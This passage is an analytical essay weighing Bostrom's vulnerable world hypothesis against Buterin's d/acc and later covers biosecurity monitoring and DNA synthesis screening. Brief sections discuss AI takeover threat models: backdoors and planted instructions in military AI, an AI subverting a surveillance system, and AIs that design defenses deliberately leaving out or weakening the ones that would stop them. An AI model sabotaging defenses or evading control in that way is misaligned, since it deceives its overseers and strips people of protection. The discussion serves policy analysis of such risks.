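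Catching almost every attacker also means suspecting many innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000 worldwide. The system would have to clear the other 9,999 while still catching nearly all the plotters. If it wrongly picked out one innocent person in 1,000, there would be eight million innocent prisoners, a thousand for each plotter.

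These figures treat all the attacks as a single wave. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, spreads the danger over time. In his model, *E* is the number of people or groups with the means to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that any given one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *y*, and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. With a million capable people and a yearly chance of one in a billion for each, the median is about 700 years, but the risk of collapse within the first ten years is about 1 percent.

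To estimate how large *E* could become, Sotos counted people who had published papers indexed under genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more. If some discovery gave all those people the means, and one in a million of them used it each year, civilization's median survival time would be about four years. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts would extend it to about 3,900 years. A benefit that large explains why someone who takes the hypothesis seriously might accept a great deal of surveillance. But the model assumes that every attack succeeds once launched, and publishing papers on genetics is only a rough guide to who could build and release a weapon. The model is therefore better evidence of how small risks multiply than of how long civilization will last.

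### What Bostrom does not claim

Press reports made the paper sound like a recommendation for mass surveillance. According to Futurism, a technology news site, Bostrom argues that mass government surveillance "will be necessary". The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell gave a similar impression with its headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. But Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper identifies what a civilization would need to have a *general* ability to survive black balls, including ones nobody has foreseen. The misreading is understandable, since he states the requirement bluntly in his summary for policymakers and presented the freedom tags in a TED talk.

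The paper stops short of recommending more surveillance and global governance. Such a recommendation would require the hypothesis to be true, which Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The benefits of surveillance would also have to outweigh its harms, and he says almost nothing about the harms because he considers them well known. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to its probability, though other reasons could outweigh it. In the meantime, he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer control over who can make DNA.

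The argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, so it doesn't support tracking protesters. But it doesn't require that power to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose order on everyone else in an emergency. That standard is nearly the opposite of the favors-the-many criterion, though he acknowledges that people may want legitimacy for other reasons.

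Better domestic surveillance does little to stop states from attacking each other. Unless states also have a reliable way to settle their disputes, Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control is at least as likely to increase Type-2a dangers as to reduce them. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance is also developing much faster than global governance, so the world could end up with the surveillance he proposes but not the global governance it would need to be safe.

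### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post named after the paper, the economist Robin Hanson questions the evidence for a claim common in the technology world, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than somebody could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg had looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

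Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh the extreme but unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent against those it would cause. He thinks anyone who looks for overlooked benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for overlooked harms.

One reply is that a black ball would come as a surprise, so people should expect to see no trend before someone draws one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each protected by a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could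 start a blaze that spreads across the planet, because burning magnesium can draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a long safe record can reflect ignorance of the danger.

This reply describes a danger that nobody can check for, because it leaves no trace in advance. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis cannot be tested in the usual way, since it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly version as obvious without defending it. Hanson's point seems strong against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but weak against the hypothesis itself. It also bears on timing, because without a visible trend it is hard to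 say why work on a Panopticon should start this decade rather than another.

### How many people would do it?

The figure of 8,000 attackers may be far too high. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among eight billion people "at least a handful" will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but a handful is about a thousand times fewer than 8,000. They list severe mental illness, personal trauma and private belief systems among the possible causes. They also argue that an individual would find it much harder to carry out such an attack than a group would, and the members of a group usually have to share an ideology. Few ideologies could motivate such an attack. They discuss three candidates: the beliefs of cults that want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strict form of the moral view that reducing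 suffering is all that matters.

The need for a group also helps the police. Somebody who wants to end the world and needs four partners has to find them, and each approach risks reaching an informer or a person who is horrified. Ordinary detective work might catch such a group without anyone having to watch the whole population, but it doesn't always work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Even so, the cult's ambitions far exceeded its abilities, and Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on an existential scale in the near to medium term.

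Estimates of the number of potential attackers conflict less than they seem to, partly because they count people with different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) includes people like school shooters, who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Bostrom's one in a million refers to people who would each destroy a city if it were easy, and there are surely more of them than people who want everybody dead.

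A smaller residual greatly weakens the case for surveillance if each attack destroys a city, since losing a few cities would not devastate civilization in his sense. It weakens the case much less if one attack could kill billions, because even a handful of attackers would then be too many. The protection that comes from an attack requiring a group may also not last. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves describe how advances in biotechnology keep reducing the education and skill needed to engineer a microbe.

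### Antidotes, maps and new enemies

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that faster progress might be safer than controlled progress. He suggests that every black ball probably has at least one antidote somewhere in the urn. For example, good vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered disease. If so, it helps to draw many balls at once, because the antidote may then arrive with the danger. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball half the time. If they draw five at a time, it comes before the black ball or in the same handful about 72 percent of the time.

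The argument depends on two assumptions. First, Tabarrok assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe. Bostrom leaves open whether attackers would keep the advantage even in that world, so the argument takes for granted much of what is in dispute. Second, in the urn analogy, an antidote is ready as soon as it is invented. Sotos points out that unless people are vaccinated beforehand, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the germ, and then develop, test, manufacture and deliver a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Faster research shortens only some of those steps.

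In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), Ćirković offers two proposals as additions to Bostrom's program rather than criticisms of it. One is that researchers could map how technologies lead to one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and find the black balls before anybody reaches them, instead of treating invention as a blind draw. Such a map would help governments aim their restrictions, but it would also guide attackers. This is Szilard's dilemma again, because the mapmakers could not explain which research to avoid without hinting at what it might produce.

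Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people. He claims that totalitarianism turns a significant number of people against humanity, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance leads to totalitarianism, it could create more of the attackers it was meant to stop, and governments would respond with still more surveillance.

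How much this radicalization matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If surveillance stops half of all attempts, doubling the number of people who make them cancels the benefit, but if it stops 99.9 percent, their number would have to grow a thousandfold. The effect is therefore a serious objection to partial or unreliable surveillance, which is the kind states are most likely to build first. Ćirković supports the claim with a novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but he does not count the people surveillance has radicalized, so the size of the effect is unknown. He also accepts that something like the Panopticon could still be necessary if the world turns out to be unlucky enough.

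## The reply that the center is itself a danger

Bostrom's argument shows what powers a government might need, but covers little of what else the government might do with them. Buterin objects in *d/acc* that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He is answering people who want to speed up defense but don't mind who controls it. He quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag, from the High-tech Panopticon, as the extreme form of what they might accept.

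### When the center causes the harm

Buterin's examples come from Covid, and some are much better established than others. The strongest is about the World Health Organization (WHO), which announced in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne and did not plainly say otherwise until late 2021. Buterin's interpretation is that "centralized epistemology" was to blame, which roughly means letting one body settle what everyone treats as known. The WHO could not stop anyone from disagreeing, and Japan was already telling people to avoid closed, crowded rooms in March 2020. But many governments and hospitals followed the WHO's advice, so they made the same mistake at the same time.

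The most serious example, the Covid pandemic, is disputed. Buterin writes that it may have come from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it. He adds that several major governments had funded such work. In *My techno-optimism* he wrote only that Covid "may or may not" have leaked from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Governments fund this kind of research partly to prepare for pandemics, so if the laboratory explanation is right, research meant partly to protect people caused millions of deaths.

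His remaining example is the backlash he blames on compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates. Few people doubt that the backlash happened, but people dispute how much of it the compulsion caused, and nobody can yet know how long it will last. The example also leaves out any lives the measures saved.

None of these institutions had been captured, and as far as anyone knows, the people running them were trying to protect the public. A center can therefore do great harm by mistake as well as through abuse. But these examples are evidence against central oversight only if centers fail more often, or more badly, than the alternatives, and three cases from one pandemic can't show that.

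### The ruler's attention

Buterin begins his argument about abuse with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not be everywhere, so he had to rely on local agents, who diluted his orders, and there were always places he had no time to think about. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. Buterin expects AI to remove the limit on a ruler's attention, because software can collect information about everyone and interpret it.

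He illustrates this with OpenAI, which in 2023 served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, or one employee for every 200,000 customers. He fears that similar methods could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, keep tight control of a country. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989 for 16 million people, or one for about every 180. At OpenAI's ratio, it would have needed only 80. Answering a customer's question is much easier than finding and arresting a dissident, so the real number would be higher, but it could still be a small fraction of 91,000.

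A ruler also needs people who will obey. Buterin writes that humans in the chain of command have prevented nuclear wars, let the Berlin Wall open and saved lives during the Holocaust. Robot soldiers would remove that check. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar point in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Anyone who wants to launch a coup today needs many people to cooperate, which limits how abhorrent the coup can be. Hadshar expects that limit to disappear once AI systems can do those people's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways someone might take over the AI that runs an army, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattacks.

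A small group could also capture power without a coup. Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts to voters who no longer have jobs, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People go along with this because they are getting richer. If capture can happen this gradually, a safeguard triggered only by obvious abuse may never take effect.

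This research consists of scenarios and reasoning about incentives, because no one has yet used AI to take over a state in this way. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at the level of late 2025. The argument is strongest for systems that combine information and enforcement, the two things a usurper would need. A camera network gives its operator information, but officers still have to make the arrests. An operator that also has machines to make arrests needs almost no one's consent.

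### Could anyone undo it?

Past tyrannies ended, but Buterin thinks a captured defense system might not, which would make the danger harder to tolerate. Opponents of earlier regimes could hide and regroup somewhere distant, but he writes that a totalitarian regime with modern AI could watch so much of the world that it stayed "locked in" forever. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the abolition of slavery and votes for women each required people to shift the structure of power. If earlier rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement, many such improvements might never have happened.

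Hadshar's explanation depends on there being rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with countries that were organized differently. A single power ruling the whole world would have no competitors to defeat it or expose its failures. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world, though Hadshar says it isn't clear that such binding agreements will be technically possible.

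This reply is awkward for Bostrom's argument, because he thinks some threats would require effective policing in every country. If one country builds a surveillance state, its neighbors can still shelter exiles and set a better example. A worldwide system under a single authority would leave no such neighbors, so the most protective form of central oversight would also be the hardest to reverse.

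Still, the claim that capture would lead to permanent tyranny needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Surveillance would weaken popular revolt and exile, but it might do less about quarrels within the ruling group, whose members control the system. Permanent tyranny is therefore a real possibility, but nobody has shown that it is the usual result of capture.

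### Ten years' delay or a monopoly

In November 2023, Buterin ran informal polls on whether people would rather see one group get highly advanced AI a decade before anyone else, or have everyone wait ten years. He asked on three platforms about three possible monopolists: a company, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

Buterin admits that each poll was small but thinks the uniform result makes up for it. If the polls were independent and people were evenly split, all nine would favor delay about one time in 500. But the polls were not independent, because most respondents had chosen to follow Buterin or people like him, and many of them dislike central authority. Polling the same kind of audience nine times, or polling more of it, does not correct for that. The polls are therefore very weak evidence about the public, though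 they are good evidence that this audience distrusts all three kinds of monopolist, including the multinational body that many proposals for safe AI rely on.

The votes also provide little evidence about centralized defense. The question was about who should build a powerful technology, but a government that watches for germ weapons might leave building AI to others. Enforcing a delay would also take powerful international institutions, by Buterin's own account. People who voted for delay over monopoly may have imagined a delay that needed no enforcement.

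Buterin suspected from the results that licensing rules, which restrict AI development to fewer organizations, had met resistance because people don't want anyone to monopolize something so powerful. He asked whether it might be more popular to ban the most advanced research outright and require any permitted models to be open source.

### Making dispersed power safer

Refusing to trust a center leaves Bostrom's problem unsolved, because spreading power widely also gives more people the means to do harm. Buterin addressed this in a July 2025 response to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills almost everyone. Buterin wrote that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep people safe. He wanted defenses to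 do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

He had two reasons. First, in a world without a dominant power, each state's attempt to police everyone would look like a threat to the others. Second, a powerful AI could subvert a top-down defense and use it to attack. The second reason widens the idea of capture to include AI, because a system that can find and stop anybody on Earth would be as useful to a hostile machine as to a dictator or a corrupt official.

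Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* also mentions the vulnerable world hypothesis, and it argues that d/acc makes dispersed power safer. This connects the two halves of his program more clearly than the example of Switzerland did. Dispersing power protects people from the center, but they still need good defenses against one another. If those defenses don't work, the case for dispersing power becomes much weaker.

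Power also will not stay dispersed without effort. Buterin doubts that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be stable, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Its developers try to prevent any single program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from more than 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people worked to reduce it. He writes that many markets tend toward monopoly, and that an AI that can improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance.

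Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Bostrom's remedy, a world government, would increase the danger even if survival were all that mattered. A government that has to guard humanity for centuries must first stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and prevent any invention that might create a rival. It would need powerful weapons and an AI that watches everyone. It would also look for destructive technologies, the black balls in Bostrom's urn, because they would help it stay in control, and it would stop everyone else from developing antidotes.

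Tabarrok also distinguishes having the power to solve a problem from wanting to solve it. Governments could stop subsidizing wasteful farming, but almost none do, because the small groups that benefit lobby hard and each taxpayer pays little. A world government could spread the cost of such favors over billions of people. He therefore prefers to leave most choices about technology to researchers, companies and donors, whose mistakes other people can offset by choosing differently.

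Tabarrok's argument works best against a permanent world state with nearly unlimited powers. Governments might instead watch a few dangerous activities closely until better defenses exist. Tabarrok accepts some measures of this kind, and counts the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons as a success. But he thinks a temporary system is safe only if there is a reliable way to take its powers back, and Bostrom does not provide one. Letting individuals choose is also risky, because other people's good decisions can offset a wasteful research project but may not be able to offset the release of a deadly germ.

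### Both dangers in one inequality

Buterin and Bostrom each describe a disaster that the other's approach might allow. One way to compare them is to give each danger a yearly probability:

- *a* is the chance of a catastrophic attack in a year without central oversight.
- *r* is the share of those catastrophes that oversight would prevent.
- *c* is the chance that someone captures the system in a year.
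- *k* is how bad capture would be compared with the catastrophe, so *k* = 1 means equally bad.

If a catastrophe does damage *D*, the expected loss without oversight is *a* × *D* a year. Oversight removes a share *r* of that loss but adds an expected loss of *c* × *k* × *D* from capture. *D* cancels out, so oversight is worth its risk only if

*a* · *r* > *c* · *k*

If *a* is 1 percent, *r* is 0.8 and *k* is 1, the chance of capture must stay below 0.8 percent a year. If distributed defenses such as air filters and fast vaccines halve *a*, the limit falls to 0.4 percent. These numbers are all illustrative.

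| Case | *a* | *r* | *k* | *c* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Distributed defenses halve the danger | 0.5% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Oversight stops half as many catastrophes | 1% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Capture is permanent and five times as bad | 1% | 0.8 | 5 | 0.16% |
| People can reverse capture, and it is a tenth as bad | 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8% |

Yearly percentages make these limits look stricter or looser than they are. A system with a yearly capture risk of about 0.7 percent has an even chance of being captured within a century. It would pass in the starting case but fail once distributed defenses had halved the danger. With a yearly risk of 0.4 percent, the chance of capture within a century would still be about one in three.

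The attacks and the quality of policing are the same in the last two rows, but the limit differs by a factor of 50 depending on whether people could reverse a capture. Two people who agree completely about the attackers can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects a captured system to last forever and the other expects it to collapse within 20 years.

The formula leaves out the money and privacy that people lose to oversight even when nobody abuses it, as well as honest mistakes like the WHO's. It also treats the two dangers as separate, though each can cause the other. A government that has just lost a city might impose a much harsher system in a panic, so preventing attacks can also prevent tyranny. Conversely, if Ćirković is right that totalitarianism turns people against humanity, surveillance would raise *a*. Distributed defenses may also stop attacks that the police would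 have stopped, which would lower *r* as well as *a*. And *c* should include only the risk that the system adds, since a country without a surveillance network can also become a dictatorship.

Nobody can measure *a* or *c* for events that have never happened, and *k* is partly a judgment about values, so the inequality cannot give a precise threshold for approving or rejecting a real system. It does make it harder to defend a system by citing only the size of the threat, or to reject one by citing only the possibility of abuse.

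### If there is little time

Better defenses take time to build. In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed accelerating good technologies would be a fine plan if strong AI were 50 years away. But they thought AI able to match people at most tasks might arrive in three years, and superintelligence three years later. In that case, people would also have to slow down dangerous technologies through regulations that upset powerful interests.

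Buterin conceded that the 2023 essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In 2025 he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away. His first choice was liability, which lets people be sued for certain kinds of damage they cause. He preferred this partly because it doesn't depend on guesses about how AI will develop. A California bill, SB-1047, had applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model nearly as good as the best for about $6 million.

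He considers four groups who might have to pay:

- **Users** decide what an AI does, so making them liable gives them a reason to keep control of it. It also gives companies less reason to spy on customers or to shut out whole regions. But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe.
- **Deployers**, who offer AI as a service, usually have more money and can influence how safe it is.
- **Developers**, who build the AI, also have money and influence, though it is harder to link what they did to a particular misuse.
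- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI took over their computers or laboratories and used them to do catastrophic harm. Buterin likes this idea because it would push everybody to secure their own systems.

The fourth kind of liability addresses the underspending in Nagaraj and Lee's model. The firm in the earlier example had no reason to spend $20,000 a year on a safeguard that saved it only $10,000. If it also had to pay for the other firms' losses, the safeguard would save it $40,000 a year, so the firm would buy it. Courts would have the power to award damages after a breach, but nobody would need to watch the firm's traffic beforehand.

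Liability works least well in the cases that best support Bostrom's argument. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter someone who expects to die in the attack. It also deters less when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns, since a company worth $100 million has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 million one. Buterin admits that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. If he were convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to pause most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two. He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because five years from now a laptop will probably be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

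Buterin also argued that short timelines should speed up defense. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. Kokotajlo agreed that this would work if a friendly rival existed, but he expected power to be too concentrated by then and thought even a six-month lead might be decisive. Tom Davidson, who has co-authored research with Hadshar on AI-enabled seizures of power, replied that a takeover would take years of physical construction, so a rival six months behind could still matter. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly a small lead in software becomes control over the physical world, and neither side has direct evidence.

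Some proposals for slowing AI development now treat concentrated power as one of the dangers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox present a similar proposal, Plan A, that aims to spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, so most people would have lost the power to strike, which Hadshar counts among the main checks on elites. A verified slowdown also needs inspectors, but inspecting a limited number of companies and data centers gives an operator much less power over ordinary people than watching eight billion people.

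### If nobody has a shield

Some attacks may have no good defense. Kokotajlo would also rather protect potential victims than hunt down attackers, but he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because they can't armor everyone well enough to make killing impossible. He wants to choose between the two approaches case by case. Buterin had already accepted part of this argument in *My techno-optimism*, where he wrote that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain and that nobody wants to live in literal body armor.

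His 2025 response admits that its arguments about biological defense do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), which immune systems might fail to recognize. He replies that mirror-life weapons would not give an AI the sudden, clean victory that AI 2027 describes, and that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That may be right about an AI with a lot to lose, but it doesn't help against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members might be satisfied with partial success.

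Even where a defense is possible, somebody has to build it. In a comment on the same post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why, before chatbot-encouraged delusions became a problem, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that in AI 2027 all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and those AIs would also design the defensive technology. They could leave out any defense that would stop them, or build it badly.

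Davidson thought people might notice this, since a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defenses and compare them with the AI's own list. Kokotajlo doubted that a missing item would prove anything, because people often disagree about priorities. Demski's objection points to a condition that is easy to overlook when applying the favors-the-many criterion. If every household runs its own protective software but one company's AI wrote all of it, the company still controls what the software does, even though the households control their copies. Such defenses are distributed only if their design is open to independent checking or they come from several independent makers.

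Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building a single AI hegemon is not the only path. He wants countries to regulate advanced AI together, through an authority closer to the United Nations Security Council than to a world ruler. He and Buterin disagree about how much protection people could get without any such authority.

### "Naive defensive acceleration"

A different group of critics doubts that new defenses reliably make people safer. The essay against "naive defensive acceleration", which first appeared on The Course Correct, argues that there is no single offense-defense balance to improve. The balance depends on the particular attacker, defender and objective, and a change that helps in one conflict can do harm in another.

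It illustrates this with three imaginary countries. Countryland builds impenetrable walls against two neighbors, Nationplace and Stateground. The walls make it much harder for Nationplace to invade. But Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious germs, which it has never used because the disease could spread back across the border. The walls remove that risk for Stateground, so they leave Countryland more exposed to a germ attack.

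Real governments have faced similar problems. Missile defenses can destabilize a nuclear standoff, because a country that can shoot down its rival's missiles may feel freer to strike first. According to the essay, nearly 50 years of research on military conflict suggests that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. It recommends putting more effort into institutions that maintain alliances, investigate risks and neutralize threats.

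This is a good reason to check each defense against more than one attacker, but it gives only limited support to central oversight. A worldwide surveillance system is also a defense with side effects, since other countries could see it as preparation for conquest. The essay also grants that in some conflicts it makes sense to treat the defenders as the good side throughout. Its example is a lone bioterrorist, the kind of attacker on whom Bostrom's case for surveillance mostly depends. An air filter in a school gives no government a reason to strike first, and it doesn't make a lone attacker any safer from the germ he releases.

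The criticism applies more strongly to Buterin's hope that innovation will also restrain states. His 2023 essay does consider politics, crediting the recovery of the ozone layer to an international agreement, and by 2025 he had added liability and the hardware pause. But a liability rule needs courts that powerful defendants can't ignore, and a pause needs governments that trust one another enough to accept it. Hadshar warns that such measures can simply move the danger elsewhere. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to abuse theirs. Audits for secret loyalties in AI models could stop a company from planning a coup, but they would also remove a hidden safeguard that a well-meaning company had built to disable its models if a government tried to misuse them.

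## Biosecurity: watching for pathogens and hardening against them

Buterin and Bostrom disagree about how closely to monitor people, but both support monitoring for pathogens. Buterin recommends testing wastewater for unusual pathogens, and in 2002 Bostrom included sensors in a list of biological defenses to develop faster. Sewage can show that a disease has reached a city without showing who has it, whereas contact tracing has to identify particular people to work. Companies that make DNA to order fall somewhere in between, because they can check who their customers are but have no reason to know about anyone else.

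### What sewage gives away

A wastewater program takes samples at a treatment plant, and a laboratory measures how much genetic material from specific viruses they contain. A more ambitious method sequences all the genetic material in the sample. This can reveal a germ nobody thought to look for, but it takes far more sequencing because human viruses make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. The laboratory and the health agency see the results, and many agencies publish them.

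In 2022, British laboratories repeatedly found poliovirus in samples from Beckton, a sewage treatment plant that serves about four million Londoners. Officials offered a booster vaccine to every child in London aged one to nine, so they didn't need to know who was shedding the virus. The city recorded no cases of paralysis.

In spring 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues tested sewage sludge daily for ten weeks at a plant serving about 200,000 people around New Haven, Connecticut, to measure how much warning it could provide. Coronavirus levels ran six to eight days ahead of officially reported cases and one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. But when the researchers dated each positive test by the day of the swab, the lead over cases shrank to two days at most, so most of the advantage came from slow reporting. If cases double every four days, responding a week earlier means facing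 about 30 percent as many cases, compared with about 71 percent when responding two days earlier.

Testing travelers can also provide early warning. A program backed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pooled nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at four American airports. Between September 2021 and January 2022, it found one subvariant of the coronavirus a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and a second subvariant 43 days before. Laboratories already knew how to find this virus, however, and there is much less evidence on spotting an entirely new one.

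In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange counts detection among the few biological technologies that clearly favor defenders. Moulange's example is forensic software that can detect whether somebody engineered a pathogen and trace it to a region or even a laboratory. Such a tool might deter an attacker who fears retaliation, and it is useless for making a weapon.

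The privacy of sewage monitoring depends on how many people are upstream. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested all 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two infected students without symptoms. This was good epidemiology, but a sampler on a smaller building could point to a single family. Sewage also carries traces of drugs. European researchers use it to compare drug use between cities, which exposes no individual, but police could use the same method on one apartment block. A legal minimum on the number of people behind each sample would prevent much of this intrusion. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) set out a new national approach to biosurveillance, and such a minimum would fit well in plans like these.

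### Checking orders for DNA

Researchers who need custom DNA usually send the sequence to a company, which makes and ships the molecule. Newer "benchtop" machines let a laboratory make its own. Both methods turn a design on a computer into physical material, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the key point for intercepting misuse.

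As Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check both the sequence ordered and the customer. Software compares the sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the company can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order, or tell the authorities. A consortium formed by the leading companies has done this voluntarily for years. By a common estimate, its members hold about 80 percent of the world market, so at worst one order in five gets no check. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that voluntary screening has limits because each company pays for its own screening, while society as a whole gets the security benefit. The result is the same underspending that Nagaraj and Lee found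 among financial firms. One remedy is a law that requires every supplier to screen.

No such law was in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union in late 2026, but the United States had come closest. On 5 November the White House issued a policy for everyone who takes federal money for life-sciences research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main duties, which take full effect in October 2027. Grant recipients must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop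 machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with a limited exception for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The earlier American framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Verification is an improvement, but the new policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. According to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A bipartisan Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every company selling to American customers, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. Industry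 mostly wants such a law. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, in place since October 2024, applies to all users and providers operating in the country, but compliance is voluntary. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government was considering a law that would require customer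 checks and reports of suspicious activity.

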